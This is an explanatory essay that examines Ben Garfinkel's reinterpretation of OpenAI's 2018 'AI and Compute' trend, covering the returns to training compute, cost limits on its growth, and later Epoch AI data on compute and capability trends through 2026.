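# Ben Garfinkel's "Reinterpreting AI and Compute" and what compute trends say about AI progress

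## What OpenAI measured and what Garfinkel argued

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest AI projects had been doubling every few months. Many readers took this as a sign that very capable AI was near. That December Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (2018) that the finding could easily support the opposite view. If the finding was true, he wrote, then each increase in computing power had produced less progress than people thought, and the increases could not go on for long.

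Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported the finding in OpenAI's *AI and compute*, published on 16 May 2018. OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco.

### How OpenAI built the chart

A neural network learns by processing many examples and adjusting its internal numbers, which requires arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, normally counting only the final training run. A single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, is called a FLOP (short for "floating-point operation"). Because the totals are so large, Amodei and Hernandez used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The doubling time of a quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate is how long it takes to double.

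OpenAI tracked compute per model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because it thought this number was most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

The chart has 15 systems. The earliest is AlexNet, the 2012 network that made neural networks the standard tool for recognising images. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is one of the latest. Those in between include systems for translation, speech recognition and video games. Amodei and Hernandez picked results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute.

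OpenAI estimated training compute in two ways. When it knew a network's design, it counted the operations needed for one example and multiplied by the number of examples processed in training. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed and the length of training, assuming that the chips did useful work at about a third of their rated speed.

AlexNet allows both. For the first method, the network needs about 0.75 billion paired multiply-and-add steps to process one image. Each pair counts as two operations, and learning from an image costs about three times as much as merely processing it. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

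1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI's own total is slightly lower, at 4.7 × 10^17, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. For the second method, AlexNet's creators had reported training on two graphics chips for between five and six days. Each chip had a rated speed of 0.00158 petaflops (10^15 operations a second):

2 chips × 0.00158 × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The two results differ by about 7 percent. OpenAI also used both methods on other systems, where the gap is wider but never large.

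| System | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chip time (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search (network design) | 22 | 31 |

Some data points are less certain than these. For Google's translation system, OpenAI knew how much compute a research version took but had to guess how much more the production version took. It put the multiple between 10 and 100 and used the geometric mean, about 32. OpenAI said it aimed to be accurate within a factor of 2 to 3 across the whole chart.

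### The result and its correction

Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, training compute grew 300,000-fold, and the best-fitting line through the points has a doubling time of 3.4 months. These figures are consistent, since a 300,000-fold increase is about 18.2 doublings, which would take 62 months, or a little over five years, at that rate.

Errors of the size that OpenAI admits would barely change this trend. If the AlexNet estimate were three times too low and the AlphaGo Zero estimate three times too high, compute would still have grown about 33,000-fold, doubling roughly every four months.

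The choice of systems matters more. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* later used about ten times as much data and estimated a doubling time closer to six months. That is still far faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

OpenAI revised some of the figures on its page after publication. The original opening, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) copied out a day after publication, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. It compared this with an 18-month doubling under Moore's law, which would have produced only a 12-fold increase over the same period. The revised figures are 3.4 months, two years and 7-fold. The change in OpenAI's doubling time is trivial, since the original caption already gave the fitted value as 3.43 months, but the new Moore's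 law figures make the contrast with ordinary hardware progress somewhat greater. People who quoted the trend in 2018 mostly used the older figures, and Garfinkel rounded the doubling time to three months.

In 2019 OpenAI added older systems, going back to 1959, to its analysis. Until 2012, the compute used in notable results had doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. Anyone who assumed that this rate had continued after 2012 had badly underestimated the growth in compute, and Garfinkel's argument is about what such a person should now conclude.

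### From the chart to "near-term AGI"

OpenAI concluded that compute had been "a key component of AI progress", so as long as the trend continued it was worth preparing for "systems far outside today's capabilities". It attached fairly serious caveats. More compute seemed to improve performance predictably, but only "within many current domains", and sometimes it just exposed the weaknesses of existing algorithms. An appendix lists important results that needed very little compute. One is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind later language models, which used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, compared with about 1,700 for AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth would stop in the short term, but added that past trends were not enough to predict how long it would last or what would happen meanwhile. OpenAI did not mention artificial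 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do.

Six weeks later, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, cited the compute trend in testimony before two subcommittees of the US Congress. A section of the written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* (2018), argues mainly from that trend that AGI could arrive sooner than people commonly expect. Brockman reasoned that AI depends on algorithms, data and compute. Compute was growing at an extraordinary rate, and data was getting easier to obtain because newer systems could learn from unlabelled text or use compute to generate their own examples. Since two of the three bottlenecks were easing, Brockman expected breakthroughs to "continue apace or even accelerate". But nobody knew whether the algorithms would prove good enough, so it seemed "unwise to be too confident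 in either direction".

Speaking at the U.S. House of Representatives hearing on 26 June, Brockman compared the growth so far to a phone battery that once lasted a day and now lasted 800 years. In another five years, it would last 100 million years. The last figure assumes that the trend continues at nearly full speed, which Brockman said OpenAI expected from proven hardware alone. On whether this would be enough for AGI, Brockman said, "We can't confidently rule it out," but added, when pressed by a congressman, that "it doesn't mean that it's going to happen soon". Another witness, Timothy Persons of the Government Accountability Office, replied that many experts were "mildly skeptical" about the pace. The day before, in an interview that ran as VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018), Brockman had described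 the field as "in a bit of a fog" about whether its current ideas would go further.

So Brockman claimed only that AGI might come soon. Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018) reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, made much the same claim in a keynote that November: "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility". Sutskever showed the 300,000-fold growth alongside a list of deep learning's achievements, such as the fall in the error rate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.1 percent in 2016.

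Some readers outside OpenAI independently drew the same conclusion. The Effective Altruism Forum post *On AI and Compute* says that the analysis at first "seemed like evidence that powerful AI is closer than we think".

### Garfinkel's argument

Garfinkel accepted OpenAI's data and disputed what people were doing with it. The argument has three steps:

1. If people were underestimating how fast compute was growing, then they were overestimating the returns on it, that is, how much AI improves for each doubling of training compute.
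2. If people were underestimating how fast compute was growing, then they were also overestimating how sustainable its growth was.
3. Suppose that growing compute is one of the main drivers of AI progress. Then, barring major changes to the status quo, progress should slow down fairly soon, and people should expect to be underwhelmed by how far AI has come when it does.

The first step of Garfinkel's argument is easier to follow with some arithmetic, which he doesn't provide. An observer in early 2018 who knew the field's achievements and assumed that compute had kept pace with Moore's law would have thought they took a 7-fold increase in compute, or about 2.8 doublings. They actually took 18.2 doublings. Since the achievements are the same, each doubling must have contributed about six and a half times less than the observer believed.

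The second step also depends on the fact that money and physics limit how far compute can grow. Growth at the pace of Moore's law can continue for decades before it reaches a distant limit, but a 3.4-month doubling time multiplies compute by about 40 billion in ten years. Garfinkel expected the trend to meet physical and financial limits within the decade, and he relied for those limits on Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), an earlier guest post for AI Impacts.

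Garfinkel's third step combines these points. Because returns to compute are low, AI should be at a disappointing level when the growth in compute stops, and because that growth is unsustainable, it should stop soon. His claim that each doubling of compute brings only a small gain is consistent with his supposition that compute is a main driver of progress, because small gains add up to a great deal over 18 doublings. OpenAI makes the same supposition. A reader who rejects it, and thinks that AI advances mainly through better ideas, has no reason from this argument to expect a slowdown, but also loses most of the reason to be excited about the chart.

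Because of the "if" in steps 1 and 2, the argument applies only to people who were surprised by the growth rate. Someone at a leading laboratory who already knew the rate would learn nothing from OpenAI's chart and would have no reason to lower their estimate of the returns to compute.

Garfinkel then argues that the pessimistic reading is "something like the default one", and that whoever wants to treat AI differently from other sciences should give clear and compelling reasons. Garfinkel allows that such reasons may well exist. In many other sciences, research spending and other inputs are rising fast, and as far as Garfinkel knew, people nearly always treat this as bad news. In the pharmaceutical industry, spending on research has grown exponentially while progress in developing new drugs has only held steady, a pattern known as "Eroom's law" (Moore's law spelled backwards). Garfinkel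 also cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2018), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which discusses agriculture and chip manufacturing in a similar spirit.

The comparison with the drug industry shows that rising inputs are not good news in themselves, but it is less useful as a guide to AI. Drug output stayed flat while spending soared, whereas most people thought AI's results were improving quickly. The open question was how much each doubling of compute had contributed to that improvement.

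Garfinkel adds two qualifications in his notes. First, if some fixed amount of compute, perhaps one estimated from the human brain, would nearly suffice for human-level AI, then faster growth in compute does bring human-level AI closer. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make every part of that case convincing. Second, OpenAI's data covers only the best-resourced projects, so it implies little about future progress if that progress depends on the computing power available to a typical talented researcher.

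### What the post leaves open

Garfinkel concludes that OpenAI's data alone should not substantially raise anyone's probability of "near-term AGI", though he does not say that AGI is far off. He also cautions against being too quick to take the data as a sign that dramatically more capable systems are coming soon.

The first version of Garfinkel's post may have been blunter. AI Impacts published it in December 2018 and revised it "slightly", at Garfinkel's request, on 9 February 2019, without specifying the changes. Rohin Shah summarized the original at Christmas 2018 in *Alignment Newsletter 38*, a regular digest of AI safety research (Shah 2018). His summary already includes the overestimated returns, the unsustainable growth and the coming slowdown, so the core of the argument was there from the start. But Shah describes a stronger conclusion than the revised post's, that the data are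 "evidence against near-term AGI". That may reflect Garfinkel's original wording, or only Shah's compression of it.

Garfinkel's argument contains few numbers that can be checked against later events. He gives no date for the slowdown beyond "pretty soon" and the note about limits within the decade, and he doesn't quantify the returns to compute or forecast when AGI will arrive. He also doesn't say how much of the growth in compute came from better chips and how much came from spending more money. OpenAI touched on that split, and Carey based a cost calculation on it.

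## Does faster compute growth mean lower returns?

In 2018 nobody had measured the returns on compute. The first step of Garfinkel's argument infers them from something OpenAI had measured, the growth of compute. A simple equation makes the inference exact:

progress per year = (returns per doubling × doublings per year) + progress from everything else

"Everything else" covers better algorithms, better data and whatever else researchers contribute. People who follow AI already have a view of the left-hand side, so if they learn that compute doubled more often than they thought, they have to lower their estimate of something else on the right-hand side.

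### A worked example

Suppose AI progressed by 1 unit a year for 5.6 years, the time compute takes to grow sevenfold if it doubles every two years, and suppose compute growth caused all of that progress. Someone who assumed compute had followed Moore's law would conclude that each doubling produced 2 units of progress, but by OpenAI's count of doublings, each produced only about 0.31 units.

Lower returns don't slow anything down by themselves. At 3.25 doublings a year and 0.31 units per doubling, progress is still 1 unit a year. It slows only when compute grows more slowly, and by how much depends on compute's share of past progress:

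| Compute doubles every | Yearly progress if compute caused all of it | Yearly progress if compute caused half |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 months (18.2 doublings in 5.6 years) | 1 | 1 |
| 5.2 months | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.58 |

The middle row uses the doubling time that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives for leading language models since 2020. A slowdown of that size would be easy to miss, especially if compute caused only half of the progress.

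The equation also shows a gap in Garfinkel's first step, because returns per doubling need not be the term that falls. Someone might have thought that compute contributed only 0.1 units a year, at 0.2 units per doubling, and that researchers' ideas contributed the other 0.9. After seeing OpenAI's chart, they could keep the 0.2, raise their estimate of compute's contribution to 0.65 units, and lower their estimate of ideas' contribution to 0.35. This doesn't undermine Garfinkel's pessimism, since progress would still drop to 0.45 units a year if compute went back to doubling every two years.

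### Could AI be better than it looked?

The inference also requires that people judged AI's capability without relying on their beliefs about compute. The forum author johncrox questioned this in *On AI and Compute* in March 2019, using a rough formula: capability = compute × algorithms. Compute had grown 300,000-fold, while someone who assumed Moore's law would have expected 7-fold growth, a difference of about 43,000 times. So either algorithms were worse than that person thought or capability was higher. Johncrox's first reaction was that capability must be higher. As johncrox reads him, Garfinkel holds capability fixed and concludes that algorithms were worse. Johncrox thought Garfinkel was probably right about the default, but saw "some leeway to revise Capability upward", because nobody can observe capability precisely.

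A commenter asked whether johncrox would agree with Garfinkel if everyone knew that AI would reach human level once it could master Atari games from only 10,000 samples of play. Johncrox said yes, provided that people had already known roughly where AI stood on that measure and how fast it was advancing, but doubted that anyone could find such a measure. The commenter replied that researchers' intuitions already serve as a weak version of one, so people who had extrapolated from them without knowing how fast compute was growing should now expect AGI later than they did before.

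Garfinkel's inference is fairly secure for progress on tests like ImageNet, because in 2018 people could see how fast error rates were falling without knowing anything about compute. It is much weaker for the distance to AGI, which nobody could measure with a test. Garfinkel also gives no evidence of how many people had underestimated the growth in compute.

### Drugs and computer chips

Garfinkel's claim that pessimism is the default reading rests on direct measurements of falling returns in other sciences. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), which named Eroom's law, Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

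In both cases the input is research effort, which produces new results every year even if it stays constant. Training compute, by contrast, adds to progress directly only while it grows, because a second model trained with the same methods and the same compute will be about as capable as the first. AI's closest counterpart to Bloom's measure would be the improvement in algorithms per researcher, which OpenAI's chart doesn't measure.

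The chip industry is also an odd model for a coming slowdown. Chip density kept doubling for more than four decades, even as each researcher achieved less and less, because the industry could afford to keep adding researchers. At the pace OpenAI reported, AI's compute grew 18-fold in about 14 months. The comparison therefore supports Garfinkel's second premise, that the growth can't last, more than his first.

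### Measuring the returns directly

Since 2020 researchers have estimated returns by training the same kind of model at many sizes. They usually track a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls as a power of training compute, a pattern known as a scaling law. Each doubling of compute cuts the part of the loss that training can remove by about the same percentage. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.093, or about 6 percent per doubling. They also cite a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues with an exponent of 0.154, or about 10 percent.

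These gains are small, as Garfinkel's argument suggests they would be. But at 6 percent each, 18.2 doublings would cut the removable loss by more than two-thirds.

The returns also depend on how developers use the compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase into larger models and relatively little into more training data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the two should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer who switched to the newer method could match the old results with 3.7 times less compute at 2023 scale.

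Loss is a weak guide to what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50 percent of the time. Most of the tasks involve software. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) relates time horizon to compute within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share nearly the same methods but differ in compute. The horizon grew as compute to the power 0.454, so each doubling of compute lengthened it by about 37 percent. The same exponent fitted both families well, although the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The researchers estimated Qwen's horizons from other benchmarks.

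Whether returns on compute look low thus depends on the scale used to measure progress. A steady 6 percent cut in loss looks like diminishing returns, while a steady 37 percent increase in the length of tasks looks like compound growth. Garfinkel's post doesn't choose a scale. His comparison between what people believed and what was true works on any of them, but "underwhelmed" is harder to define without one.

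### How much of the progress came from compute?

The worked example did not show how much of the progress came from compute. Researchers now estimate this with a version of johncrox's formula. They measure how many times less compute a newer method needs to match an older result, then calculate "effective compute" by multiplying that factor by the amount of compute used.

Gundlach and colleagues cite two estimates of past savings. Danny Hernandez, co-author of OpenAI's compute analysis, and Tom Brown found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimate a saving of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, while compute rose about ten-million-fold. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a more recent saving of 3.5-fold a year, with an interval from about 2 to 37. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys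 the literature and gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with a range from 2 to 50.

Comparing each estimate with the growth in compute gives a rough share. The last two rows of the table use Epoch AI's figure of 5-fold yearly growth in the training compute of leading language models.

| Saving from better methods | Compute's share of progress | Progress left if compute doubled every two years |
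|---|---|---|
| 44-fold, 2012–2019 (images) | 81% | 0.3 |
| 22,000-fold, 2012–2023 (language) | 62% | 0.5 |
| 3.5-fold a year | 56% | 0.6 |
| 10-fold a year | 41% | 0.7 |

Garfinkel's supposition that compute was a main driver of AI progress looks right for the period OpenAI's chart covers. It looks less secure for recent years, though the range on the last estimate alone puts compute's share anywhere from 29 to 70 percent.

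The last column assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate if compute grew more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues assume that methods would improve more slowly too, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also take compute. In their model, halving the growth in compute halves the growth in time horizons, or cuts it by about 45 percent when human researchers are included. On their assumption, if compute growth fell from 5-fold a year to doubling every two years, progress would continue at about 0.2 of its old rate, compared with 0.6 or 0.7 in the table. They also apply the model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that case, the model puts the first AI with a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029.

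That result comes from assuming that compute is the bottleneck in research. This assumption rules out AI systems speeding up the discovery of better methods without much more compute.

Gundlach and colleagues have experimental evidence that methods and compute are hard to separate. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than 10-fold, far short of 22,000-fold. But the saving from one of them, the switch from LSTMs (an older network design) to transformers, grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they estimate a total saving of about 3,360-fold from all the innovations they considered. The switch to transformers and the newer recipe for dividing compute between model size and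 data account for 88 percent of that saving, measured on a logarithmic scale.

If this is right, much of the progress that the table lists under better methods would not have happened without more compute. A slowdown in compute growth would then slow progress more than the last column suggests. But Epoch AI points out that the experiments stop at about 10^18 FLOP and that the conclusions are extrapolated five orders of magnitude further. It also thinks that better data, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, explains a large part of the savings. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 essay, compares the training data and model designs of 2019 with those of recent years and finds that better data brought most of the gain.

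The transformer result also limits how far ahead anyone could have projected Garfinkel's first premise. Most systems on OpenAI's chart used older designs, so even a perfect estimate of their returns would have been too low for language models a few years later, because transformers improve more with each doubling of compute than LSTMs do.

### Faster progress since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Dividing both figures by 2.3 doublings of training compute a year gives 6 points per doubling for the newer trend and 2.6 for the older one.

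Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, but this doesn't show that the returns on training compute rose, because several things changed within the same few months. Developers began to use far more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying problems and receiving rewards for success. Models also began to use much more compute while answering, which doesn't count as training compute. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, a set of coding problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

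OpenAI's models are a good example of progress without larger base models (models before reinforcement learning). SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains came from reinforcement learning and other later training.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that such gains required little additional compute only because reinforcement learning initially used almost none. Ord estimated that raising a typical benchmark score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 100 times more compute to answer questions, or about 10,000 times more for reinforcement learning. A 10,000-fold increase adds little to total training compute when reinforcement learning starts as a tiny part of it. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the rest of training, each further tenfold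 increase multiplies the total several times over. Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025 and that the other leading developers were close.

In early 2026, johncrox returned to the question in *METR Time Horizons*. METR's time horizons had doubled every seven months in the original data, but about every three and a half months among models from 2024 onwards. Johncrox concluded that progress depended less on compute than people had believed, because developers had made two extra years' worth of progress without costs rising any faster. But johncrox also expected reinforcement learning to become expensive, and guessed that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027.

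Whitfill and colleagues found that each doubling of training compute lengthened the horizon by 37 percent in the Llama and Qwen models. If the same was true of these newer models, 5-fold yearly growth in compute explains a little under a third of the three-and-a-half-month pace. It would have explained about three-fifths of the older, seven-month trend.

The remainder could come from better methods and data, from longer answers, or from reinforcement learning that produces larger gains from its compute than Ord estimated. Outsiders can't tell these apart because developers publish too little about how much compute they use for reinforcement learning.

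## How long could the growth in compute last?

Garfinkel's second premise is that the growth in compute was less sustainable than people thought. OpenAI's own explanation of the growth supports this. Better chips had helped, but the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Between 2012 and 2014, most results on OpenAI's chart used one to eight graphics chips. From 2014 to 2016, the large ones used 10 to 100, and then new training methods and specialised chips raised the limit again. Going from eight chips to 80 is cheap, but a developer who repeats that tenfold increase every year soon has to spend large sums.

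OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and that physics would limit their efficiency, but it thought growth could continue for several more years. The hardware behind the largest training runs had cost less than $10 million to buy. Most neural-network computing went into running finished models, so companies could afford far more chips for training than they were using. The world also spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

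### Carey's cost calculation

Carey tried to work out how many years the growth could last. The calculation depends on how much the largest experiment cost in 2018, how fast that cost was rising, and the most that anyone would pay.

Compute was growing tenfold in a little under a year, while the price of a given amount of computing was falling tenfold every four years on the long-run trend, or every 12 years on the more recent trend. Falling prices offset very little of the growth, and Carey estimated that the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

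Carey started from AlphaGo Zero, which he roughly estimated had cost $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. DeepMind had trained the system on hardware worth up to $35 million, but used the same hardware for other projects. At Google's public rental prices, the final run would have cost $35 million, and Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was a tenth of that.

Carey set the spending ceiling for a company at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google then spent on all research and development in a year. He set the ceiling for the US government at $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, about the share that went to the Manhattan Project. He also considered whether specialised chips might make computing 1,000 times cheaper than it would be under the ordinary trend.

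| Who pays, and the most they would spend | Carey's limit | Corrected limit |
|---|---|---|
| A technology company, $20 billion | 3.7–4.6 years | 3.5–4.2 years |
| The US government, $200 billion | 4.9–6.0 years | 4.5–5.5 years |
| The US government, with chips 1,000 times cheaper | 8.2–10.2 years | 7.7–9.3 years |

The last column corrects a small error. Compute took 0.97 years to grow tenfold, but Carey's formula uses 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year. The correction shortens each limit by 7 or 8 percent, which barely changes the conclusion that the trend could last between 3.5 and 10 years.

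Carey called these figures upper bounds because the trend could end sooner if, for example, AI research turned out to be less economically useful than expected. The trend could last much more than a decade only if the economy grew tenfold or more every year.

Carey thought Brockman's forecast that the trend would last five more years was bold, because by then private companies would have fallen behind it and the government could have kept up for only one more year.

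### The record barely moved

The compute used in the largest training run almost stopped growing just as OpenAI described the trend. AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, used 1,860 petaflop/s-days by Carey's figure. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in May 2020, used about 3,640. So the record did not quite double in more than two and a half years, compared with about ten doublings in the three years up to 2018.

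Brockman's five years ended in mid-2023. At the rate on OpenAI's chart, compute would have grown about 200,000-fold in that time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in training, according to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*. That is only about 125 times as much as AlphaGo Zero used.

Part of the explanation is that AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master were unusual systems to end a trend line on. Most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data, and DeepMind spent far more on them than anyone was spending on other models. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. But even without them, Epoch AI found that growth among the ten largest models at any time slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year. Including them lowers the later rate to 3.3-fold.

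Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that early deep learning used much less computing power than was available. Once researchers saw that larger experiments worked, they could catch up quickly with small clusters of chips. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to assemble. If this is right, the 2018 trend was largely a one-time catch-up, and it would have ended no matter how much money companies had.

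Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser (2022) examined the limits again in a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also called *AI and Compute*. They extended the 3.4-month doubling and priced the resulting models at Google's rental rates. A model on the trend line would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. By October 2022 it would have cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, and by May 2023 as much as the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson. In June 2026 its cost would have passed US GDP.

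Falling compute prices made little difference to this result. The crossing point moved from June 2026 to November 2026 if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already.

The 3.4-month doubling trend had in fact broken well before they wrote. They describe it as continuing more or less uninterrupted until GPT-3, but they also put GPT-3 at 600,000 times AlexNet's compute, only twice the 300,000 times that AlphaGo Zero had already reached in 2017.

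Garfinkel was therefore right that the 2018 rate couldn't last, but the financial limit he cited from Carey played little part in ending it. Lohn and Musser thought GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million to train. Even starting from Carey's figure of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, the largest runs would have had to cost 2,000 times as much to reach the limit for a company.

Lohn and Musser also named two physical limits, the supply of chips and the difficulty of splitting a model across them. By the end of 2025, training a model on the trend line would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. The largest models had also outgrown single chips, so developers had to divide each model among many chips, which then spent time waiting for each other's results. A single copy of Megatron-Turing, a 2021 language model, occupied 280 chips. Lohn and Musser thought that managing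 the flow of data between chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

Lohn and Musser estimated that a hypothetical GPT-4 with 100 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and about $200 million. Little more than a year later, OpenAI released the actual GPT-4, which had used about half that much compute.

### Fivefold a year

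Epoch AI has found that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is slower than the roughly tenfold yearly growth in OpenAI's chart but much faster than Moore's law, and it has lasted longer than the period OpenAI studied. Someone who read Garfinkel's post as a forecast that compute growth would soon return to its pre-2012 pace would have been wrong.

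The record runs show both the pause and the recovery. The largest run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Period | From | To | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2017 | AlexNet | AlphaGo Zero | about 11-fold | 3.4 months |
| 2017–2020 | AlphaGo Zero | GPT-3 | 1.3-fold | 32 months |
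| 2020–2025 | GPT-3 | Grok 4 | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months |
| 2017–2025 | AlphaGo Zero | Grok 4 | 2.8-fold | 8 months |

If the 2018 rate had continued until Grok 4 came out, the record would have been about 50,000 times higher than it was.

Nobody has disclosed a larger training run since Grok 4. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have risen about tenfold in the 17 months to December 2026, to around 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either growth in the largest runs has slowed, or someone has trained a larger model without disclosing it. The second is quite possible, since Epoch AI has had little data on closed models since early 2025.

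Growth in compute at least paused in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 for pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of that year. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months, and OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. He did not expect a pretraining run of that size before 2027. He also thought it unrealistic for a company to release a model 100 times larger every two years, because its computing capacity would have to grow tenfold annually, about the rate on OpenAI's 2018 chart.

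How long fivefold annual growth can last depends on how much of it comes from spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year. Together, these imply 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the measured growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 76 percent of this combined growth and better hardware for the rest.

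The match is less close than it appears, because the hardware figure starts in 2023 and the compute trend starts in 2020. Price-performance also improves in jumps. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Under Epoch AI's other estimate of price-performance growth, 1.35-fold a year, spending would account for 81 percent of the growth in compute. Carey's 2018 assumptions imply a share between 76 and 92 percent, so spending has remained the main source of growth.

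If companies stopped increasing their training budgets, better hardware alone would double compute every 21 to 28 months. That is about the pace of Moore's law, and it is the slow case in the previous section's capability estimates.

### What could slow it next

Leading AI companies have expanded faster than the supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 percent of the operational stock at the end of 2025, so they can keep outgrowing it for some time. If they started at 20 percent and their computing power quadrupled each year while the world's stock tripled, they would use about 80 percent of it within five years.

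After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. For them to keep quadrupling, the world's capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI considers possible, it would have to exceed $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. It doesn't expect growth in compute to stop suddenly, because even constant spending would add to the stock of chips for years.

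Chip production is already growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but that slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

At these rates, the share of the world's new chips needed for the largest training run about doubles each year. You's figure of 200,000 chips is only a little more than 1 percent of the roughly 16 million (measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100) that Epoch AI thinks were operating at the end of 2025. A share of that size could double every year for about five years before it reached half. The total supply of chips is therefore a more distant limit than the budget of any one company.

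A related limit is how many chips a developer can put in one place, since training across several sites is less efficient. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Training runs have also become about 1.4 times longer each year. Together, these trends allow training compute to grow about 4.6-fold a year, close to the actual rate.

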